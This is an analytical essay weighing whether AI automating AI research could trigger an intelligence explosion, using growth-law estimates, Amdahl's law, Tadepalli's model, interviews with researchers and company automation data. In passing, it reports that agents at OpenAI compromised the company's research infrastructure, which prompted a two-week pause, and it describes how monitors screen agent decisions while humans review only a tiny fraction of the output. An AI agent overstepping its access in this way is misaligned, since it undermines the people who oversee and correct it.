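
An advocate of an intelligence explosion can deny that past returns to hardware are strong evidence about future returns to AI research, or accept diminishing returns and show that growth could accelerate anyway. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu took the second route in a 2023 analysis of the world economy. They found that growth could be faster than exponential even if returns to the inputs that can keep multiplying were well below proportional. In their model, the exponent measuring these returns could be as low as 0.68, where 1 would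 mean proportional returns. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that this works only if the spread of new knowledge fully makes up for the diminishing returns.

Thorstad does not claim that diminishing returns rule out an explosion. Anyone can offset them by assuming stronger growth, but Thorstad wants evidence for that assumption. This demand seems fair, and it counts heavily against Bostrom's 18-month doubling. It has less force against the recent case, which relies on attempts to estimate r from data. That case also defines an explosion as years of AI progress in months, a lower bar than the one Thorstad attacks. But the estimates mostly concern software efficiency, and nobody has shown that general intelligence rises in step with it.

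### Naam on why no explosion is visible

Ramez Naam, a futurist who predicted early on that solar power prices would fall, accepts in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that AI already helps to improve itself. But he estimates from current data that the feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

If the strength of the loop works like k in Yudkowsky's reactor, a loop five times too weak has a k of 0.2. One unit of progress leads to another 0.2 units, then 0.04, and so on, for a total of 1.25. A loop ten times too weak gives a total of 1.11. AI's feedback would then add between 11% and 25% to the progress that people and chips produce. Any company would want that gain, but it would not be a self-sustaining chain reaction.

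Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarizes Naam's argument in four points. AI can automate only short pieces of the research process. Each increase in its ability speeds up research by less than the last. Keeping up the pace takes exponentially more chips and money. Naam also saw no sign in September 2026 that AI progress was accelerating.

In October, Naam (2026) expressed doubt in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that large numbers of agents working in parallel would bring dramatic gains. One reason, according to *Lossy self-improvement*, is that as a company puts more agents and computing power into a problem, the agents duplicate more work and more gets lost along the way. The essay also revives the "complexity brake" of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who held that the more scientists learn about intelligence, the harder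 further progress becomes. On this view, AI becomes central to AI development but does not cause a sudden takeoff, because friction uses up much of each gain.

Advocates object that the loop's strength today is a poor guide to its strength later. The growth law partly supports this objection, because even in a world heading for an explosion, the loop would look weak until AI supplied a large enough share of the labour. But the loop would also look weak in a world where it never strengthens, so a low reading before full automation doesn't show whether an explosion is coming.

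Later evidence has weakened Naam's fourth point. In November METR guessed that AI had caused most of a recent acceleration at Anthropic, although, as Smith notes, part of the evidence is not public. Naam had allowed for this kind of correction, noting that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that better data are needed. Naam also expects AI to advance far faster than almost any other technology, and objects only to the idea of a sudden jump to superintelligence.

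### Organisations as the slowest part

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the pace of social change will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on those capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor made an earlier version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They described AI as transformative but still an ordinary kind of technology, like electricity and the internet.

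Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. AI may speed up drug discovery, but testing a drug on patients still takes years because of regulation and the risk of harm. They go further than many sceptics by asking whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing and how regulators might work differently. They treat the pace of institutions as something people can change, at least in part.

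Someone could agree with all of this and still expect an intelligence explosion. A new training method doesn't need a clinical trial, so AI companies might fit years of AI progress into months while hospitals and courts change slowly. For institutions to prevent the explosion itself, and not only delay its effects, the outside world has to slow AI development too.

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (Cotra and Narayanan), a conversation with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, Narayanan has argued that it does. They discuss self-driving cars and AI agents that book travel. Such systems must fail in real conditions before they can learn from those failures. Developers have to wait for that data, and people may not want to be test subjects while developers fix the bugs.

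Advocates reply that AI research is unlike driving because its experiments run on the company's own computers and nobody outside has to put up with the failures. They also expect better research to produce systems that need less real-world practice, which is plausible but so far mostly a prediction. But human limits exist inside AI companies too. Anthropic's employees already produce more work through their agents than they have time to read. The company could remove that limit by reading less, and whether it does depends on how much risk its managers, investors and regulators will accept.

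Kapoor and colleagues also cite the experiment with unpublished NeurIPS questions, in which expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. Salvaggio relies on the same study, so the two citations count as one piece of evidence. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat such tests with newer models, so the result could change.

### What AI researchers told interviewers

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 AI researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies and four had done so before. Nine were academics, including five PhD students. The rest came from other companies and nonprofits.

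Only Field read the transcripts for recurring themes, and the team used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to sort people's positions on the main questions. The team found participants through papers on the subject, conference workshops and personal recommendations, so the group probably thinks about automated research more than most AI researchers do. The interviewers defined research automation loosely, as AI that can "meaningfully contribute" to frontier models, which makes agreement easier. The reasons people gave are more informative than the counts, which are rough.

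Seventeen participants described a similar path in which AI gets very good at coding, then takes over research subtasks while people set the direction, and eventually runs whole research projects. A professor predicted that people would become the bottleneck by then and that companies would do everything they could to remove them, which is the opposite of what Drexler's model requires. Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 transcripts contained technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven participants cited computing power as a limit, and five cited data.

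Fifteen distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them said instead that AI can produce any number of ideas but has trouble telling the good ones from the bad.

The interviewers also asked what would change people's minds. The milestones included:

- AI completes tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours. One company researcher thought this was about five doublings away and assumed a doubling every four months, which points to spring 2027.
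- AI writes 10,000 lines of code without an error. A professor said that such a system could rewrite most of PyTorch, the software that many researchers use to build neural networks.
- AI trains a model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) almost entirely by itself, even if it can't do so reliably.
- AI proposes a new approach to post-training and confirms that it works on a model of about 30 billion parameters.
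- AI makes researchers ten times as productive.
- Models get better at judging research ideas, including in areas that their training did not cover.
- People can no longer understand how a model works.

Most of these concern carrying out research, which AI has since become much better at. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged, a figure Salvaggio cites, yet Anthropic still employs thousands of people. Coding milestones have turned out to be a poor test of whether AI can replace researchers. The milestone about judging ideas in unfamiliar areas would be a better test, because the sceptics say AI lacks that skill.

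The clearest split was between companies and universities. Most researchers at frontier companies saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics varied more and several saw major obstacles. To explain the split, participants said that people inside the companies have watched earlier objections fail, but also that those companies attract believers and gain from exaggerating. In their view, universities reward criticism, and one PhD student said that raising the subject there could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

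Participants also disagreed about whether companies would release AI that could speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep it internal, and a fifth expected a public release. Those who expected secrecy mostly cited competitors and scarce computing power. Those who expected release cited the need for revenue. One company researcher added nearly the same argument that Hanson had made 17 years earlier, that AI companies know very little about other fields and would gain more by trading with people who do.

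### The facts in dispute

Both sides agree that AI already contributes to AI R&D and will contribute more. They differ on these points:

| Question of fact | People and institutions keep setting the pace | Automated research outruns them |
|---|---|---|
| Can AI choose research questions and drop failing ones? | Not reliably, and more practice on checkable tasks won't fix it | Not yet, but it will learn to, as it learned to code |
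| How much do extra copies add? | Little, because they repeat each other's work | A lot, because a company can set millions of them to different problems |
| What are the returns to research effort under full automation? | Below 1, or soon to fall below it | Above 1 for many doublings of software quality |
| Is the loop's present strength a good guide? | Yes, and it is several times too weak | No, because human work holds it back until AI does nearly everything |
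| Can one company supply its own improvements? | No, it needs other firms' inventions and data from real use | Yes, nearly everything it needs is in its data centres |
| How quickly will people hand over decisions? | Over years, as organisations and rules change | As soon as keeping people involved costs a company its lead |

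## Whether AI can do every part of AI research

Suppose AI takes over 90% of the work of AI R&D and does it 100 times faster, while people do the other 10% at their old speed. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 0.9 days of AI work and 10 days of human work, so it finishes about 9 times sooner. If AI takes over 99% of the work, the project takes just under two days, which is about 50 times faster. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. When AI does a share α of the work s times faster,

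overall speed-up = 1 / (α/s + 1 − α)

Even if s is infinite, the speed-up can't exceed 1/(1 − α), which is 10 when α is 90%. Once AI is fast, making it faster adds very little, and the speed-up depends almost entirely on how much work is left for people.

### Moving people to the work that is left

That calculation follows one project, but a company runs many at once and can reassign its staff. Suppose it has 100 researchers, ten of whom do the tasks AI can't do. If the other 90 leave, each project finishes sooner, but the ten can handle only as many projects as before, so the company produces no more research. If the 90 join the ten, the company can handle ten times as many projects. This assumes that the 90 are as good at the remaining tasks as the ten, which is doubtful if those tasks depend on the judgment of the company's best people.

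The company might also substitute abundant work for scarce work. Instead of asking a senior researcher to think hard about which five experiments to run, it could run fifty. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other. At σ = 0, research requires experiments and thought in fixed proportions, so extra experiments are useless without a matching amount of thought. Between 0 and 1, extra experiments help, but a shortage of thought still limits total research output.

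Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, works out the most research a company could produce if it had unlimited AI labour:

ceiling = L(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

If AI automates 90% of research tasks (α = 0.9), moving all human research labour (L) to the remaining tasks raises output tenfold. That is the whole gain if automated work cannot substitute for human work (σ = 0). If it can partly substitute (σ = 0.61), output rises by up to another factor of about 37, so the ceiling is about 370 times what the staff could produce alone.

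| Share of work automated | Speed-up of one project, if AI is 100 times faster | Ceiling at σ = 0 | Ceiling at σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 2 times human output | 6 times |
| 90% | 9 times | 10 times | 370 times |
| 99% | 50 times | 100 times | about 130,000 times |

The two right-hand columns differ so much because nobody knows σ for AI research. Tadepalli takes 0.61 from an Epoch AI model of how automation would affect the economy. Economists usually base such values on how easily machinery replaces workers in general. The few estimates for research itself range from no substitution to easy substitution. The figure of 130,000 is best read as a sign that other limits would matter more.

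The ceilings also assume unlimited AI labour. If a company's AI systems supplied 100 times as much labour as its staff, Tadepalli's formula would give about 68 times human output at 90% automation and σ = 0.61, well short of the ceiling of 370. Getting closer to the ceiling requires more AI labour, and on a fixed stock of chips that means AI must use less compute to do the same work.

### Why AI must become both more capable and more efficient

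The growth law introduced earlier treats research labour as a single quantity. Tadepalli points out that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model avoids this implication by separating progress in capability from progress in efficiency. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. *Efficiency* is how much output AI produces on those tasks per unit of inference compute, the computing power used to run finished models.

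The number of people and chips stays fixed, and the loop works like this:

1. The chips, multiplied by the efficiency of the AI, give the supply of AI labour.
2. The company divides people and AI labour among the tasks so as to produce as much research as it can. Call the result R.
3. Research raises the level of technology, A, according to the same growth law, with R in place of E and with λ and β as before.
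4. Each 1% increase in A raises efficiency by η% and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%.

Progress keeps accelerating if two conditions both hold:

efficiency condition: λη > β

capability condition: λμ > (1 − σ)β

If efficiency improves fast enough but capability does not, AI labour grows, but the people doing the remaining tasks limit research output. That limit rises too slowly to make up for ideas getting harder to find. If capability improves fast enough but efficiency does not, AI can do more tasks, but the company has to spread nearly the same amount of AI labour across them. Tadepalli compares efficiency to population growth because it adds researchers.

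Each condition can be written as a rate of return that must exceed 1. Efficiency returns are λη/β, which equals the r of earlier sections when η is 1. Capability returns are λμ/((1 − σ)β). The lower of the two determines whether progress speeds up or slows down in the long run.

In this model, progress can accelerate even though AI never automates every task, as long as the share left to people shrinks quickly enough. Chan and colleagues cite a similar result by Davidson and three co-authors for an economy in which AI automates both software and hardware research. But if the share stops shrinking, μ is zero and the capability condition fails, however small the share is. Progress would jump and then eventually slow down. A sceptic therefore only needs to show that some necessary part of the work will stay with people, even a small one.

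Tadepalli calls the outcome a software intelligence explosion, but the conditions are for self-sustaining acceleration, which in the equations ends in singular growth. The conditions don't determine how soon progress would start to accelerate, or whether years of progress would happen in months before something else stopped it.

### Turning time horizons into a share of research

To test the capability condition, Tadepalli needs to know how fast the human share is shrinking. Nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do, so Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI systems. A system's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

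That length doubled about every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, or every 131 days counting from 2023. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude Opus 3 managed four-minute tasks in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed 90-minute tasks a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks a year after that. METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, near the limit of what its tasks could measure. Requiring 80% success shortens the horizon but hardly changes how fast it grows. Chan and colleagues say that, by some tentative extrapolations, AI will be doing months-long research projects by mid-2028.

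Tadepalli then assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and no longer ones. The share of work that each doubling of the horizon automates depends on how working hours are divided between short and long tasks. From 96 of METR's tasks, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work still left to people.

The capability returns come from five numbers. The tail index, 1.31, describes how quickly long tasks become rare. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to better software, since the model holds computing power constant. Horizons grow at a rate of 1.93 a year and research staff at 0.86 a year, both in natural logarithms. With σ at 0.61, this gives

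capability returns = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

or 3.45 before rounding the inputs. At σ = 0 the same calculation gives about 1.35, so even with a fixed recipe the central estimate passes the test.

For efficiency, Tadepalli pools four estimates of how fast software reduces the computing power needed to reach a fixed result. Together they suggest about a 2.5-fold improvement a year, while research staff grew about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the two growth rates is 1.07, barely enough. Tadepalli then drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, 200,000 times:

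| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Draws in which the condition holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Both above 1 | | | 49% |

The 49% is the share of draws that met both conditions, and Tadepalli warns against reading it as the probability of an explosion. The draws came from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, some of which is poor. The four estimates of efficiency growth range from 9% a year to more than a tripling each year. The share of draws that met both conditions rose from zero in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth to 85% in the fifth with the fastest. Efficiency was the weaker of the two conditions in 80% of draws, so on these numbers the work left to humans is probably not what would prevent an acceleration.

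That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that AI can do all tasks up to a certain length. A senior researcher might need ten minutes to decide that a training run is failing and should be stopped, and an AI that can write software for a whole day might still get that decision wrong. If the hard parts of research are short decisions scattered through the work, each doubling of the time horizon will remove far fewer than 60% of them. METR's tasks also come from a test set and may not resemble the daily work of an AI company.

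Tadepalli acknowledges several limitations. The model leaves out experimental compute, which may be the most serious bottleneck. It can't describe full automation, because it always leaves something for people to do. If AI became better than any person at choosing research directions, the model would count this only as greater efficiency on that task, so it leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman judgment. Some of the growth rates also cover different periods, with staff growth running from late 2022 and the main efficiency estimate covering April 2024 to November 2025.

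### How much of the work AI does now

Companies have started to publish figures on their own automation, and some make it sound much more complete than it is. Claude wrote 80% of the code merged at Anthropic in May 2026, measured by lines, up from the low single digits in early 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

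The eightfold rise suggests that research doesn't require coding and other work in fixed proportions. If it did, and coding took half of an engineer's time and AI sped up nothing else, the engineer could produce at most twice as much code, because doubling the other work would fill all of their time. Either Anthropic found ways to use extra code in place of other work, or much of the new code is longer or less useful than the old, and probably both are true. Employees used Claude for clean-up jobs they had put off for years, including more than 800 fixes in April for one class of errors.

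Staff impressions are no better a measure. In March, the median estimate among 130 people on Anthropic's research teams was that they produced four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) objected to a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for reasons including its sample size, its wording, and METR's own finding that people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines the separate question of whether the company as a whole makes faster progress.

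The index in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) is a better guide to the remainder. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, internal messages and documents, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude examined how people and AI carried out each kind of task. A separate Claude model then rated each category on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Anthropic weighted the categories by the staff time spent on them.

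In August, AI led 26% of the work, meaning it did most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervised. That share was under 1% in February, and Chan and colleagues put it at 1% in March. AI was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of the work, but it did no work fully autonomously.

The index measures what the company delegates to AI, which may be more or less than what AI can do well, and the ratings of Claude come from Claude itself. If the weights reflect current staff time, they will also give too little weight to jobs that AI has nearly taken over, because people now spend little time on them. Even so, 26% is a plausible value for α. It would put the human ceiling between 1.35 times (at σ = 0) and 2.2 times (at σ = 0.61) what people could produce alone. The real gain could be larger, because the model leaves out the partial help AI gives people with the other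 74%.

Anthropic's index also allows a rough check on Tadepalli's result. Between March and August, the share of work that AI did not lead fell from 99% to 74%. Using that rate in Tadepalli's formula, instead of the rate from time horizons, lowers capability returns from 3.45 to just under 1. Five months of data from one company are not conclusive, and automation may well start slowly and then speed up. But the wide margin in the capability condition comes from the time-horizon data, and the only direct data so far don't show that margin.

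By its own figures, OpenAI is at a similar stage. *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI uses this term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Until June, the research organisation's agents worked fewer total hours than its people. By mid-August, they worked 3.1 days for each human working day.

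OpenAI also used a classifier to sort its agents' output by type of work. Writing code was still a large share, technical help and monitoring of training runs had grown a lot, and high-level planning was a very small share. OpenAI measured these shares in tokens. A decision about what to work on may take one sentence, so planning would look small by this measure even if AI did all of it.

How often people stepped in is more informative. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Agents save people time on these tasks, but someone still has to notice when they go wrong, so a 90% success rate under human supervision doesn't show that agents can do the work unsupervised.

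AI's abilities are uneven even within a single kind of work, such as debugging. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade once began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the machines, and in about two hours it found the single obscure setting responsible, which would normally take two or three days. Yet Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. Debugging is therefore only partly automated, and if nobody can tell in advance which bugs AI will fail to solve, people have to stay available for all of them.

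None of these company figures shows whether AI can take a research question all the way to a good answer. The best evidence on that is the experiment with unpublished NeurIPS questions, in which the papers' own authors graded the agents' attempts. Such tests, known as shadow evaluations, are unusually realistic because they use questions that researchers chose to study, and the agents could not have learned the answers from the published papers. The graders also knew the problems well.

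The graders were not neutral, though. Someone who has just finished a paper may mark down a sensible study that took a different approach. That could account for some low grades, but not for agents sticking with failed approaches. Chan and colleagues report that an automated research pipeline had earlier produced a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a major machine-learning conference. Workshops usually accept less finished work, and one acceptance shows that AI can sometimes do the whole job, not that it can do so reliably. Even in the shadow evaluations, people had supplied the research question.

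### Research taste

The agents' worst failures were in taste, which includes choosing promising ideas, knowing which results to trust, and knowing when to give up on an approach. Anthropic tested a small part of this with records of real research sessions from January to March 2026. Its staff found 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. They showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, compared the answer with what the researcher had done. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, gave the better suggestion 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

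The researchers had chosen badly at all of those moments, so the comparison favours the models. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. The decisions were also small, such as what to try next when a training run keeps crashing. Choosing a research programme for the next year is harder to test, because nobody finds out for months whether the choice was right.

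There is some evidence that AI can judge whole research ideas. Chan and colleagues cite work in which language models, in some situations, predicted more accurately than human experts which ideas would succeed. Prediction is easier to train than most other parts of research taste because each completed experiment shows whether the prediction was right. A company with records of thousands of its own experiments has good training data for this, though most of those records concern ideas that somebody already thought worth trying.

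Anthropic argues that research taste may matter less than researchers think. Breakthroughs such as the transformer come years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. The company adds that its evidence implies "compounding acceleration" even if Claude never develops good taste, because each person would direct far more work.

AI could speed up research for a while even if people still had to set its direction. If setting direction is 5% of the work and AI does the rest, output could rise 20-fold when the two kinds of work can't substitute for each other at all (σ = 0), and much more when substitution is easier. But the total gain is capped as long as people have to do that 5%. For acceleration to continue, their share has to keep shrinking, so in Tadepalli's model it would eventually stop if AI never developed research taste.

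A company could try to make up for poor taste by testing every idea, but a fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments it can run. A million automated researchers would propose far more experiments than it could run, so choosing among them would matter more than it does now. Taste therefore seems the skill most likely to remain a bottleneck. Scores on the next-step tests are improving, though, and none of the evidence shows that current methods can't teach taste. Anthropic compares taste to explaining why a joke is funny, which AI also failed at before learning to do it.

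### Choosing questions and reviewing the work

In an April 2026 experiment, Anthropic had Claude agents work on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Each method was scored by how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing power. The agents proposed and ran all their experiments themselves.

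People, however, chose the problem, wrote the scoring rubric, and noticed that the winning method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models. The agents were very good at raising the score, but a high score didn't guarantee a method the company could use. As long as agents need a score from people, designing good scores is part of the research that AI hasn't taken over.

People make other decisions for reasons that have little to do with skill. At OpenAI, people still set research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Companies may want to keep these decisions in human hands even if AI could make them equally well. The decisions take few working hours, so they barely count when the remaining human work is measured in staff time, but a single one can delay a lot of work. After OpenAI discovered in July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure,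 it paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks.

A human decision can cut back one line of research while much of the rest carries on. In August, OpenAI imposed stricter security on its Astra models, and the computing power used for Astra-class training and experiments fell by 59% in the following week. Other models took up about 85% of the computing power that Astra had lost.

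The need for review, unlike the need for taste, grows with output. If every thousand lines of code need an hour of human reading, AI can't make up for a lack of readers by writing more code. In terms of Tadepalli's model, σ is close to zero for review, so the low ceilings in the first table apply. Anthropic reports that code review became a new bottleneck as its engineers started producing more code.

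The company responded by also giving part of the review to Claude, which now reads every proposed change before it goes into the codebase. When Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. That is useful, since expert engineers had missed those bugs, but the reviewer would have missed the rest.

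People already see very little of what the agents do. According to IT之家, Anthropic's monitoring system evaluated more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which roughly 50 go to a human reviewer. At that rate, human review hardly slows research down, and it would seriously limit research only if companies or regulators required much more of it.

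## Whether better AI researchers outrun harder problems

Even with AI doing all AI research, progress would slow if the difficulty of finding new improvements grew faster than AI's ability to find them. In most technologies that economists have studied, each further improvement has taken more work than the last.

### More researchers for the same progress

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared the growth of research effort with the growth of its results across industries, products and individual firms. In its best-known example, computer chips, the density of components has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but each doubling came to need more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then. Farming and medicine show a similar pattern. Progress looked steady only because research effort rose about as fast as output per researcher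 fell.

In the growth law, β is above zero, so a fixed research staff would make slower and slower progress. Cunningham and colleagues read the evidence as showing that such technologies can't accelerate without some additional feedback. Automated research would supply that feedback. Unlike a better chip, a better AI model can do research in its own field, so research labour would grow along with the technology.

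Over roughly 40 years, chip density doubled about 20 times while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, a little over four doublings. Each doubling of research effort therefore went with about five doublings of density, so r was about 5. If every doubling of density had also doubled the number of chip researchers, the industry would have had far more labour than it needed to maintain that pace, and progress would have accelerated. Bloom and colleagues measure effort by R&D spending, which also pays for equipment, so r for labour alone would be lower. Still, the example shows that ideas can get much harder to find while r stays above 1.

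Falling output per researcher may be a sign of fast progress. Van Reenen (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, an earlier brief on the same research, suggests that output per researcher fell quickly in chips because the industry expanded its research sharply. A larger workforce uses up the easier ideas sooner, and an automated one would do so even faster.

The estimate of r for the US economy as a whole is much lower. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reports that productivity (the output from a given amount of labour and capital) grew by 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014, while research effort grew by 5.15%. That puts r at about 0.27, which is low enough that even fully automated research would slow down.

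But the economy-wide figure is less certain than it looks. Research effort and productivity rose together so closely that 67 years of data provide only about three years' worth of information for distinguishing λ from β. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. AI software needs its own estimates, because those for chips or the whole economy may not apply to it.

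### Estimating r from past research

The growth law gives a simple way to estimate r. If A grows at a steady rate, then E^λ / A^β must be constant, so its top and bottom must grow equally fast:

λ × growth rate of E = β × growth rate of A

r = λ/β = growth rate of A / growth rate of E

In computer vision, which includes recognising objects in images, the computing power needed for a given result halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. The number of people publishing on the subject doubled about every 13 months. Dividing 13 by 9 gives an r of about 1.45.

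The shortcut works only when progress is steady. If progress was speeding up, research effort was growing faster than steady progress required, so the true r is higher than the ratio. If progress was slowing down, the true r is lower.

The error can be large, as in computer chess. Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of the efficiency of Stockfish, a free chess program, and a daily count of the tests its developers ran. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of tests gives an r of 2.4, but a statistical model fitted to the whole history gives 0.83. Chess has the best data of any software field they studied, but even there the true value could still be above 1. They measured effort by the number of tests, which depends on computing power as well as people.

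AI research has no comparable history. Often the only data available is one average rate of progress over several years, which isn't enough to estimate λ and β separately. Erdil and colleagues therefore use Bayesian inference, starting with a wide range of possible values and giving more weight to those that make the observed progress likely. Before they use any data, the 90% interval for r is 0.03 to 37. The single average for computer vision narrows it to 0.82 to 2.42. This result assumes that the growth law is correct, which one data point can't test.

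In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI applied the method to three subfields of AI. They measured research effort by the number of papers listed in OpenAlex, a public database of academic work. (Chan and colleagues describe this measure as the number of unique authors, which is what Erdil and colleagues used.) They measured progress using published estimates of how quickly training became more efficient.

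| Field | 90% interval for r, Erdil and colleagues | 90% interval for r, Ho and Whitfill |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 0.82 to 2.42 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.46 to 3.67 | 0.38 to 2.71 |
| Language models | not estimated | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 1.28 to 6.90 | not estimated |
| Linear programming (a method of planning) | 0.25 to 3.10 | not estimated |

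Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r for three subfields range from 1.2 to 1.9. The estimate for language models is the highest, and the only one whose whole interval is above 1. These results favour acceleration, but r could easily be below 1 in the other two subfields.

Ho and Whitfill then tried a different measure of effort, the staff and computing power of OpenAI between 2022 and 2025. In natural logarithms, staff grew by 0.85 a year, computing power by 1.3 and software efficiency by 1.1. They estimated that computing power made up about two-thirds of research spending. If each input counts in proportion to its share of spending, then

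r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues made a similar calculation for frontier companies. They assumed that research effort and software efficiency had both tripled each year, which makes r exactly 1. Tadepalli's estimate of efficiency returns, 1.07, is also close to the threshold. All three estimates rely on similar figures for the growth of company staff and of software efficiency, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

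Those figures for software efficiency are themselves in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues collect several estimates of its yearly growth. Dividing each by the same tripling of research effort gives very different values of r:

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | r if research effort triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training of small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Initial training at frontier scale | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
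| Initial training, 2024 estimate | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| The whole development process, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| The whole development process, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |

The tenfold figure comes from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. It would put r well above 1, whereas the lower figures would mean that automated research slows down. Research effort may also have changed since these studies. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. An up-to-date estimate of r would require measuring effort and progress over the same period, and no company has published both.

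### Ten times the pace in 17 months

Chan and colleagues work out what Ho and Whitfill's central estimates would imply if AI did all the research. They assume that progress starts at its present pace and that neither computing power nor data limits it.

1. Averaging the three subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39.
2. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1.40 − 1.01) = 2^0.39, or about 1.31.
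3. Each doubling therefore takes 1/1.31, or about 76%, as long as the last.
4. A tenfold increase in the growth rate takes log₂(10) / 0.39 ≈ 8.5 doublings. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine.
5. At present, better software doubles training efficiency about every 4.5 months. Nine doublings, each 76% as long as the last, take

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

The first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months and the ninth about two weeks. At that pace, progress that now takes a year would take about five weeks. After nine doublings, software quality would have risen 512-fold, which would take nearly three and a half years at a constant pace.

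The timing of the tenfold speed-up depends on the difference between λ and β as well as their ratio, r. Halving both leaves r unchanged but delays the speed-up from 17 months to 32. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times faster, as if each researcher became more productive when more people joined, which Ho and Whitfill call unrealistic. They think the data can't determine λ and β separately, but hope that the ratio is still reasonable.

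The starting pace also matters. Doubling every 4.5 months means that efficiency rises more than sixfold a year, about twice the rate that Ho and Whitfill used for language models. If efficiency only triples each year, the first doubling takes 7.6 months and the tenfold speed-up takes about 29 months instead of 17. If the faster rate is right, and it also held while research effort was growing as Ho and Whitfill estimated, r should be higher and the speed-up could come in less than 17 months.

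The next table starts from a first doubling of 4.5 months and shows how long nine doublings take with other values:

| λ and β | r | Each doubling takes | Nine doublings take | Pace after nine doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 and 1.01 | 1.39 | 76% as long as the last | 17 months | 11 times today's |
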